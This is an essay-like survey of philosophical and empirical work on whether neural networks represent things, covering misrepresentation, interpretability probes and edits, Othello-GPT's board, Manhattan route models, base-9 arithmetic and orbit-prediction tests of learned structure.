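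A related difficulty is that a role describes how one sentence bears on others, but doesn't obviously tell us what would make the sentence true. Suppose a distant planet had an exact copy of San Francisco, including the bridge and everything written about it. A model trained there would have a state with the same role as the one in our model, but its state would concern a different bridge. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they treat reference as a part of a concept's role that is important for some concepts and absent from others. But reference is plainly important for the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, so their best examples, such as "justice" and "postage stamp", lend the bridge feature less support than they might seem to.

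One remedy draws on the theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, in which a name refers to a thing through a chain of uses that goes back to the people who first named it. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) that a language model's words could refer in this way if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. The model's words would then refer to the right bridge, whatever state produced them. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects both this remedy and the appeal to conceptual roles, arguing that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions.

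Holism is a more general problem for the theory. If a concept's meaning is its place in a whole network, any change in the network could change every meaning in it, and two people who disagree about bridges, or two versions of Claude, would have different concepts of a bridge. Piantadosi and Hill take such change to be gradual. When people discovered that water is H₂O, they enriched a concept that already had some meaning. This suggests comparing roles by similarity rather than identity, but then someone has to decide which similarities count. A model could share most of our links from the bridge to other things and still lack the one that matters for a particular question.

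Millière and Buckner also raise the doubt that correlations learned from text might only simulate inferential roles, without the norms that govern real inference. Some philosophers explain those norms through the practice of asserting things and giving reasons for them. Others start from the simpler requirement that an internal state can be correct or incorrect.

### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

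Suppose flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong, so the theory can't account for mistakes. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that most interpretability research does not deal with this problem.

Other San Francisco landmarks weakly activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature. This could be a mistake about the bridge or a correct response to something broader, such as "San Francisco sights, especially the bridge". Templeton and colleagues list several possible explanations, including that weak activity reflects low confidence, that the feature responds less to less central examples, and that the autoencoder separated the features imperfectly. More records of what activates the feature would not by themselves decide between these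 explanations, because each can be made to fit the same pattern.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the demand for possible error into one of three criteria that researchers can test. She considers a system that performs a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The lower part of the system turns an input *s* into activations *h*(*s*), and the upper part turns these into an output. The activations represent a property *Z* if they meet these criteria:

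- Information: across the task's inputs, the activations carry information about *Z*.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for *h*(*s*) to misrepresent *Z* for some input *s*.

Probes test whether a model contains certain information, and interventions test whether it uses that information. Harding adds misrepresentation as a criterion because we want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This may be false, but it makes sense only if something inside BERT can represent a noun as a verb. In Harding's account, a representation is incorrect if, when the rest of the system processes it in the usual way, the system treats the input as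 having a property it lacks. She offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

Under this definition, the amplified bridge feature is an unclear case of misrepresentation. The model treated a conversation about itself as one about the bridge, but with the feature at ten times its maximum, the rest of the system was hardly working in the usual way. Templeton and colleagues' feature for errors in code is a clearer example. Holding it at three times its maximum while the model read correct code made the model predict an error message. Holding it at a strong negative value while the model read faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the fault. These values are also unnatural, but in both cases the model responded as we would expect if the feature had wrongly represented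 whether the code contained an error.

### The case against requiring error

Yetman proposes that a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the surroundings. He presents these conditions, which do not include misrepresentation, as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

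Yetman measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is what remains once Y is known. In the experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, the probes were right 91% of the time before a correct verb and 65% before a wrong one. If singular and plural are equally common, and errors are equally likely in both directions, the uncertainty about number is one bit, and the probe's reading supplies about 0.56 bits in the first case and 0.07 in the second. Either amount meets Yetman's condition, which requires only more than zero, so the other conditions have to do most of the work.

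Yetman argues against the misrepresentation criterion using maps of Toronto. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. A driver who uses only the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure, which also depend on how the system uses the representation. Misrepresentation therefore doesn't belong in his list of criteria for diagnosing representations. He adds that knowledge is a representational state even though nobody can know something false.

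The map examples count against explaining every failure by a false representation. They are a less convincing reason to drop the requirement that error be possible, because the second map in the highway example can show most streets wrongly only because it represents them. Similarly, a person's knowledge that the bridge is orange would have been a false belief if the bridge had been grey. So Yetman may be right that error is a poor test for finding representations, while Harding is right that a representation must be capable of it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also call Harding's criterion redundant, but only for their purposes, which concern beliefs.

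Beckmann and Queloz also describe a requirement taken from Williams (2026), that the system must exploit the state in a way that explains its success at a task. They argue that amplifying the bridge feature shows that the model actively exploits it, and they credit the model with something functionally similar to conceptual understanding, the first of three levels they distinguish. But the experiment does not establish exploitation in Williams's sense, since a model that turns every conversation towards a bridge is failing at nearly all of its tasks. Switching the feature off would be more informative. If the model could then no longer name the orange bridge in San Francisco, but could still name the Brooklyn Bridge, the feature would help explain why the model normally names the Golden Gate Bridge correctly.

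### How training might set the standard

If a representation can be wrong, something has to determine what counts as right, and many philosophers appeal to its function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, and a heart that fails to pump is defective. Likewise, if natural selection preserved the frog's neural state because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to respond to flies, and it is in error when a bee sets it off. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that such theories are broadly compatible with representation in AI systems, even though language models did not evolve. Training is also a form of selection, because it keeps the internal changes that reduce error.

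This works well for grammatical number. A model predicts text better if it tracks whether the subject is plural, so training plausibly gives some of its states the function of tracking number. But the bridge is not part of the text, and training on next-word prediction rewards a model for matching what people write about the bridge, whether or not what they write is true.

Mollo and Millière (2025), as reported by Millière and Buckner, argue that a model's internal states can acquire functions that concern the world during fine-tuning, a later stage of training. Developers use fine-tuning to adjust the model towards answers that people prefer, and people prefer accurate answers. Suppose a large body of text described the bridge as grey. Training the model to predict that text would favour "grey", but raters who knew the bridge would favour "orange". Internal states that helped the model satisfy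 those raters could acquire the function of representing the bridge itself. On this account, a model does not need a camera or a body to represent the world, and having them would not be enough. Claude 3 Sonnet had gone through fine-tuning, so the argument could apply to its bridge feature, but someone would still have to show that fine-tuning preserved the feature because of its contribution to accurate answers.

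Appealing to selection also leaves open exactly what a state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the view that a toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving things, because responding to such things helped toads catch flies. On that view, a toad that snaps at a small dark pellet has perceived it correctly, whereas a theorist who says that the state represents flies would call it a mistake. Other accounts don't rely on the history of selection. Millière and Buckner mention that designers' intentions might assign functions to the states of some artificial systems, and Beckmann and Queloz cite the view that it is enough that other people can assess how someone applies a concept. Language models plausibly meet this condition, but it applies more naturally to their answers than to their activations, which users never see.

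### Tracing a wrong verb to a wrong state

Once a theory specifies what a state is supposed to represent, researchers can test whether a particular failure comes from misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner describe the procedure for grammatical number. Suppose a model is given "The author that the teachers admire" and assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The subject, "author", is singular, so the verb is wrong. Researchers apply a probe trained on other sentences to the model's activations for this one. If the probe's output is "plural", they change the activations until the output is "singular", leaving other information as it was, and let the model continue. If the model now assigns "is" the higher probability, they have evidence that an incorrect internal state caused the incorrect verb.

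The other possible results are informative too.

| Probe's reading | Verb after the correction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plural (wrong) | Right | The state misrepresented the subject's number |
| Plural (wrong) | Still wrong | The model relies on another state, or holds the number in several places |
| Singular (right) | No correction needed | The error arose later, or the model doesn't use what the probe reads |

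Giulianelli and colleagues came close to this test, but they reported totals and did not trace each sentence. Their probe was right more than half the time even before the model produced a wrong verb, so the case in the third row of the table may have been common. Correcting the model's memory reduced the number of errors by a third. Some of the failures therefore fit misrepresentation, but most remained after the correction.

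Even if the correction succeeded completely, the reason might be that a strong enough push towards "is" repairs the verb regardless of what went wrong. The correction therefore needs the same checks for unnatural values and side effects as any other intervention.

A harder problem is that the test relies on an assumption about what the state represents. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that follows the noun inside the clause. In "The author that the teachers admire", a feature like this would respond to "teachers" and could push the model towards "are". The feature would correctly represent "teachers" as plural, and the error would lie in how the model used it. But a researcher who thought it tracked the subject's number would find that it indicated "plural", switch it off, see "is" return, and wrongly conclude that it had misrepresented "author". Harding's information criterion guards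 against this mistake, because across many sentences such a feature carries little information about the main subject.

This safeguard does not rule out every rival interpretation. A state might usually match the main subject's number but switch to "plural" when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. We could say that it represents the subject's number and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "plural subject, or singular subject with a plural noun in between" and is always right. Both descriptions fit the same readings and predict the same repair. The reason to prefer the first is a claim about function, that training preserved the state because matching the subject's number gives correct verbs.

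A similar test for the bridge feature could use the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, a red suspension bridge that looks much like the Golden Gate. If the model misnamed the Lisbon bridge in a photograph, researchers could check whether the feature was strongly active, reduce its activation to the level seen when the model names that bridge correctly, and see whether the model then gave the right name. If it did, this would suggest that the feature had responded in error, provided that its function is to respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in particular. If its function is to respond to large red suspension bridges, it responded correctly and the mistake occurred later in the model.

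## Othello boards and Manhattan routes: consistency under changed conditions

Errors in the Golden Gate Bridge feature are hard to identify because nobody can say exactly what it should respond to. In a board game, the rules determine the position after every move, so researchers can compare a network's internal record of the position with the real one, square by square. They can also change a single square of that record and see what the network does.

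### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but doesn't directly show who owns each disc.

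In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves, with 60 tokens representing every square except the four that hold discs from the start. They did not give it the board or the rules, or tell it which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A second network, trained on championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

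To test whether the first network had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that opens with a disc on C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained again. On test games that included the missing quarter, the new network's error rate was only 0.02%. As Yetman argues, a look-up table would have had no entries for the missing games. Other openings can lead to some of the same boards, but the network receives only moves as input.

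Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes' error rates never fell below 20%, while those of probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%. A non-linear probe might itself have computed the board from the moves, but the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 25% on an untrained network, so the trained network must have done most of that computation.

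The editing experiment was more demanding. The researchers adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed a different owner for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each missing legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit also worked on boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, where the average was 0.06 and the network could not have taken the answers from any list of games.

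### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white.

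The two codings contain the same information once we know whose turn it is. But a black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so to recover its colour a probe must apply the rule "mine and Black's turn, or yours and White's turn". No weighted sum can express this rule. The remedy of allowing only linear maps can therefore mislead. A researcher who accepted only linear probes, and tried only black and white, would have concluded that the network kept no usable record of the board.

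The new coding also made editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. The model's predictions then had 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors per position.

Similar results hold beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the board features were very similar across models.

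A world model is an internal structure that preserves the states and relations of a domain and guides behaviour in it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that the readable, editable Othello board fits well. Under this definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, turns its activations into a simplified state of the world. The model counts as learned only if an equally simple function of the input cannot produce that state. Square occupancy fails this second condition because it can be read off the list of moves, while square ownership passes because it depends on all the flips so far.

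### A board computed by many local rules

The definition doesn't specify how the network computes the board. A person would play through the list, flipping discs after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the complete board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the board still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it seems to use more than one method at once.

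Researchers who examined individual neurons in 2024 suspected that the network computes the board using a great many heuristics, with no general procedure for flipping discs. One neuron, for example, follows the rule that if the opponent has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. The rule is often right, since a disc on D4 may have trapped the two in between, but it doesn't apply to the same pattern one row down. Later layers can correct its errors. Other neurons respond to specific patterns that make one particular move legal.

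In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the network fits this description. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one later layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons tied to one pattern. Away from the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The damage was local, as we would expect from local rules, but usually incomplete. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms contribute, and cite separate work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move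 to move without following such rules.

One could argue that the heuristics count against understanding, since flipping is one simple operation. A person who grasps it can apply it anywhere, including on a larger board, whereas a rule about A4 doesn't help at B5. Beckmann and Queloz's three levels of understanding can accommodate this objection. They present Othello-GPT as an example of the second level, where a model tracks a changing state of the world. The third level requires a compact principle that connects the facts, rather than a large stock of separate rules.

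The opposite answer is that the heuristics are only how the network tracks the board correctly. Any system must compute the position somehow, and one with eight layers may have little choice but to apply many small rules in parallel. On this view, it shouldn't matter that the rules are local if the resulting board representation is right in nearly every game, responds properly to edits and controls the moves.

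These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they concern the understanding of different things. A set of local rules could be enough for understanding the position in a game but not for understanding how discs flip. Even the claim that a model understands the position needs a further test, because rules that work together in ordinary games might contradict each other in unusual ones.

### Two routes to the same corner

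High accuracy can hide contradictions of this kind. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

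Their main case is a set of transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network was trained only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes computed after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

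Vafa and colleagues test whether such a network treats routes to the same place alike and routes to different places differently. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

- **Same place** (sequence compression): for two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations. A pair scores 0 if the network accepts any continuation after the first route but not after the second, and 1 otherwise.
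- **Different places** (sequence distinction): for two routes to different places, researchers list the shortest continuations that are possible from the first place but not from the second. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are real.

A small grid shows how a network can score badly on both measures and still drive well. Suppose intersections 1, 2 and 3 run from west to east, with 4, 5 and 6 directly below them. Cars go only east or south, and every journey runs from 1 to 6, which takes three moves. Imagine a network whose heuristic is to go east at most twice, and to go south only at the start or right after going east.

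| Turns so far | Intersection | Possible next turns | Next turns the network accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | east, south | east, south |
| East | 2 | east, south | east, south |
| South | 4 | east | east |
| East, east | 3 | south | south |
| East, south | 5 | east | east |
| South, east | 5 | east | east, south |

The heuristic fails only in the last row. "South, east" and "east, south" both lead to intersection 5, but the network accepts a further turn south only after the first, so this pair scores 0. The other measure compares different intersections, such as 2, reached by going east, and 4, reached by going south. The shortest continuations possible from 2 but not from 4 are "south" and "east, south". The network correctly accepts "south" only from 2, but it accepts "east, south" from both. Its recall is therefore 50%, and its precision is 100% because the one distinction it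 makes is correct.

Now suppose the network starts east and then chooses south whenever it accepts both directions. With no roadworks, it goes east, south, east and arrives every time. If roadworks force it to start south, it then goes east and south, off the edge of the map.

### Impossible streets and forced detours

The Manhattan networks behaved much like this one. All three chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest. Linear probes could usually read the current intersection from the activations. The new measures gave different results.

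| Training routes | Intersection read correctly | Same-place score | Different-place recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

To create detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced a set share of each network's turns with random valid ones that still left a route to the destination. When they replaced 10% of the turns, the two networks trained on shortest routes produced valid journeys only 8% and 3% of the time.

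The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a new street only when a route couldn't follow the existing ones. The map for the network trained on random walks contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. To test whether the network had the right map and made occasional slips, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just scattered slips.

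Yet the same network handled detours well, completing 74% of its journeys even with 75% of its turns replaced. The same-place measure is strict, since a single false continuation with a probability just above 1% reduces a pair's score to zero, even if the network would almost never produce it. A low score therefore indicates some inconsistency, but doesn't measure how much it will matter in practice.

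The two measures distinguish Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The network trained on championship games did badly on both measures and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. The one trained on random games did well on both and played nearly perfectly whatever moves they forced. Researchers also found the local rules in this kind of network, so a set of heuristics can be consistent. Random play probably helps because it leads to situations that good players, like sensible drivers, avoid.

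### Consistency as a criterion

Counterfactual consistency generalises these tests. To apply it, we specify a domain, a set of questions about it and a range of changes to its conditions. A system is counterfactually consistent over that range if, after each change, all its answers fit a single state of affairs that differs from the original only in ways the change would bring about. Othello-GPT comes close for changes to one square. When researchers flip a disc in its internal representation of the board, the moves it treats as legal change if they depend on that disc, and the rest stay the same. The networks trained on shortest routes fail this test when a route requires a small detour.

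A network can be consistent without being accurate. Suppose its map contains one street that doesn't exist, and it accounts for that street on every route that passes the corner where the street would be. Because it uses the same false map throughout, it would get a perfect score on the same-place measure, which compares the network with itself. The different-place measure compares it with the real map. A theorist who thinks that understanding must be true to the facts will want both measures.

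The criterion fits Woodward's view of understanding as answering "what if" questions, and it concerns behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave behaviour out of their definition. They note that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table, and see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. A linear probe can read the taxi's location from a Manhattan network with 91% accuracy, so on their approach the network could count as containing an approximate model of where the taxi is. That would be compatible with the network's failures, because a model of the taxi's location need not include a map of the streets. Chen and colleagues, who discuss Othello and the taxi routes together, observe that researchers use tests of world models both to attribute understanding and to deny it.

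Large language models can show the same mixture of success and inconsistency. Vafa and colleagues tested several on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further clues were possible matched only 21% of the time.

### Addition in base 9

Closing a street leaves the rest of the map unchanged. A more drastic test is to change the rules, for example by doing arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 10, 35 + 48 = 83. In base 9, the digits stop at 8 and each column is worth nine times the one to its right, so 5 + 8 is one nine and four units. We write 4 and carry 1, and the answer is 84. The procedure is the same except that we carry at nine instead of ten.

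In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues used eleven such pairs of tasks to test whether language models had learned general procedures or only the usual cases. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 100% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When asked to reason step by step, it got 98.2% and 38.6% right. To check that it had understood the instructions, the researchers also asked it for the number after a given one in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time.

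Chess gave a similar result. GPT-4 classified four-move openings as legal or illegal with 87.8% accuracy. When the researchers swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, barely above chance, although it always identified the pieces' new positions correctly. In most tasks the models still did better than chance under the altered rules, and those that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist. Familiarity also mattered, since GPT-4, when reasoning step by step, did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9.

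These figures are out of date, and no later study seems to have repeated the base 9 test on the models of 2026. A current model that can run code could also use it to convert the numbers, in which case the test would evaluate the model and its tools together.

Studies from 2025 still found weaknesses, but in harder tasks. *Executable Counterfactuals* distinguishes predicting the effect of a change from working out what would have happened in a particular past case. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input, and an input of 3 gave 10. To work out what an input of 5 would have given, we must first infer that the hidden number was 7, and then add it to 5 to get 12. *Executable Counterfactuals* reports that reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect at the first kind of task in code but scored less than half on the second. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* describes fine-tuned models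 that were given mathematical problems with one rule changed. They often used the rule they had memorised instead of the new one.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses a chess engine's evaluations to tell sound reasoning from failed recall. These evaluations grade moves finely, even in positions where memory doesn't help. The paper acknowledges that engines have not solved chess and don't capture everything people mean by strategy.

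### People and unfamiliar rules

Most people would also do worse in base 9, and we don't usually conclude that they fail to understand addition. Wu and colleagues reply that people may make more errors under time pressure, but not necessarily when they have ample time to think and revise. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence (what someone can do in principle) and performance (what they do on a given occasion), and suppose that people have the competence to adapt to new rules even when their performance suffers.

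The reply is reasonable, but a language model's defenders can use it too. With sixteen worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues stress that this was still below its 99.9% accuracy in base 10. But the improvement could equally suggest that the model had much of the required ability and the original test failed to bring it out. The researchers also concede that base 9 may be slightly harder in itself, because its sums have more digits on average.

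The objection has less force against the Manhattan results. A driver who knows a city should be able to get around a closed street without learning a new rule. Failing to do so is direct evidence against knowing the map, whereas failing in base 9 may show only a weak grasp of how written numerals work. How much a failure counts therefore depends on whether the changed case is part of what the system supposedly understands.

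The type of error also matters. Someone who adds 35 and 48 in base 9 and gets 74 has used the right rule but forgotten to carry, while someone who gets 83 has gone back to base 10. People make both mistakes, and both lower a total score equally, but only the second suggests that the person is using just the familiar rule.

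## Planetary orbits: what a model carries over to new tasks

Another kind of test gives the model a new task in the same domain, rather than changing the conditions of a familiar task as closed streets and base 9 do. Someone who knows Othello can quickly learn to answer a new question about the game, such as which player holds more of the edge, because they already think in terms of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to models, and counts a model as having learned a structure if it relies on that structure when it learns a new task from a few examples.

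The main example comes from astronomy. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and used this to predict where planets would appear. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. As MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out, his laws also cover the path of a cannonball and the moon's effect on the tides. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like Kepler's ellipses, something like Newton's force, or neither.

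### Extrapolating from a few examples

Infinitely many rules fit any small set of examples. To generalise beyond its examples, a learner has to favour some rules over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which states roughly that no learner beats another on average if every possible rule is equally likely to be right. A learner can do well only where its bias suits the problem. So if a network has learned the structure of a domain, it should favour rules that depend on that structure.

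Their test is called an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations. Researchers first specify the possible states of the domain and the state φ(x) that each input x leads to. They then invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each, and record its predictions m(x) for inputs outside the training examples. Several ways of extrapolating may fit the examples, so the researchers don't mark single predictions right or wrong. They look for a pattern across the tasks, using two scores:

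- **Respecting state** = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ), or how often a copy makes the same prediction for two inputs that lead to the same state.
- **Distinguishing state** = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ), or how often it makes different predictions for two inputs that lead to different states.

A network that gave the same answer to everything would get full marks for respecting states and none for distinguishing them.

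Suppose a counter starts at position 1 in a row, and each input is a list of moves. "Right" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" lead to position 3. An invented task labels each of these two positions 0 or 1, so there are four possible tasks. A network that goes by the length of the list would, after fine-tuning, give lists of one or two moves the label for position 2 and longer lists the label for position 3.

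| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Right | Right, stay | Right, right | Right, right, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two lists that lead to position 2 get the same prediction in every task. The two that lead to position 3 get the same prediction in half of the tasks, so the score for respecting state is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. In four pairs, the two lists lead to different positions. The two pairs that include the list "right, right" get the same prediction in every task, and the two that include "right, right, stay" do so in half. Overall agreement is therefore 75%, and the score for distinguishing state is 1 - 0.75 = 0.25.

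A network that relied on position would score 1 and 0.5, because the two positions have the same label in half of the tasks. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On that scale, this network would get 0.5 for both.

The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so they don't change with how the network encodes the state or whether researchers label Othello discs by colour or as "mine" and "yours". That choice of labels greatly affected the results of linear probes.

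### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems of one to ten planets, about 20 billion tokens. The model learned to predict each body's next position from earlier positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² (the share of variation in the true values that they account for) above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

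In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so the researchers used a version of the probe that measures how close two predictions are. They compared the network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. After they fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

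They also tested the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. An oracle that simply used the two labelled points with the most similar true states predicted the forces well, so the examples were sufficient for a learner that had the right state to work with.

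The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit around a much heavier sun gives almost no information about that mass. In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues therefore supplied the true force at two points in every test system, so that only distance was left to account for. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. Five samples, which they call galaxies, gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another made it proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the oracle's predictions.

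Vafa and colleagues read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five samples were different sets of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the network was the same throughout. When no short formula fits the predictions closely, a search may well return a different bad formula each time. The experiment does establish that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, and the failure wasn't limited to one kind of solar system. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which decreases with distance but still isn't Newton's law.

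Three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did little better. Vafa and colleagues gave them the positions in five solar systems and ten true forces for each, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining forces were poor. Newer models can find such a law under more favourable conditions. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in a simulated world where attraction weakens in proportion to distance instead of its square. It found the correct law and worked out which of two unexplained quantities produced the attraction and which was the inertia. But it was looking for a law and could choose its own experiments, whereas the earlier models only had a fixed list of numbers to complete.

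### Boards that allow the same moves

The researchers also ran the probe on two simpler domains, Othello and a row of up to five positions like the one in the example above. They compared networks trained to predict the next move with untrained copies that were given the small tasks without that training. The table gives the results for transformers and for LSTMs, an older type of network with a running memory.

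| Network | Five positions: respecting | Five positions: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All the trained networks almost always predicted legal moves. But training on Othello made the transformer no better at treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and worse at distinguishing sequences that lead to different boards.

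Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, since two different boards can allow the same moves. They therefore scored how well the networks distinguished different boards, separating pairs with the same legal moves from pairs with different ones. The trained transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second, and all five types of network scored higher on the second. When they fine-tuned Mamba, another type of network, to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

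Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training could cause this. Training directly rewards the network for tracking squares that affect the legal next moves, because its next prediction depends on them. It rewards tracking other squares only indirectly, because later predictions may use what the network computes now, and because the network uses the same weights throughout the game, including when those squares do matter. As this account predicts, their linear probes read the squares that affect the next move more accurately, but still read the others better than chance. A network can therefore represent the entire board and still favour the part that determines the next move when it learns something new.

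Training did help with more natural tasks. The researchers asked which player had more discs, whether Black had more in the top half or the bottom half, and whether Black had more along the edge. Training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy on the first question from 75% to 96%. All five types of network improved on all three questions, so they carried over something useful about the board, even where their probe scores had fallen.

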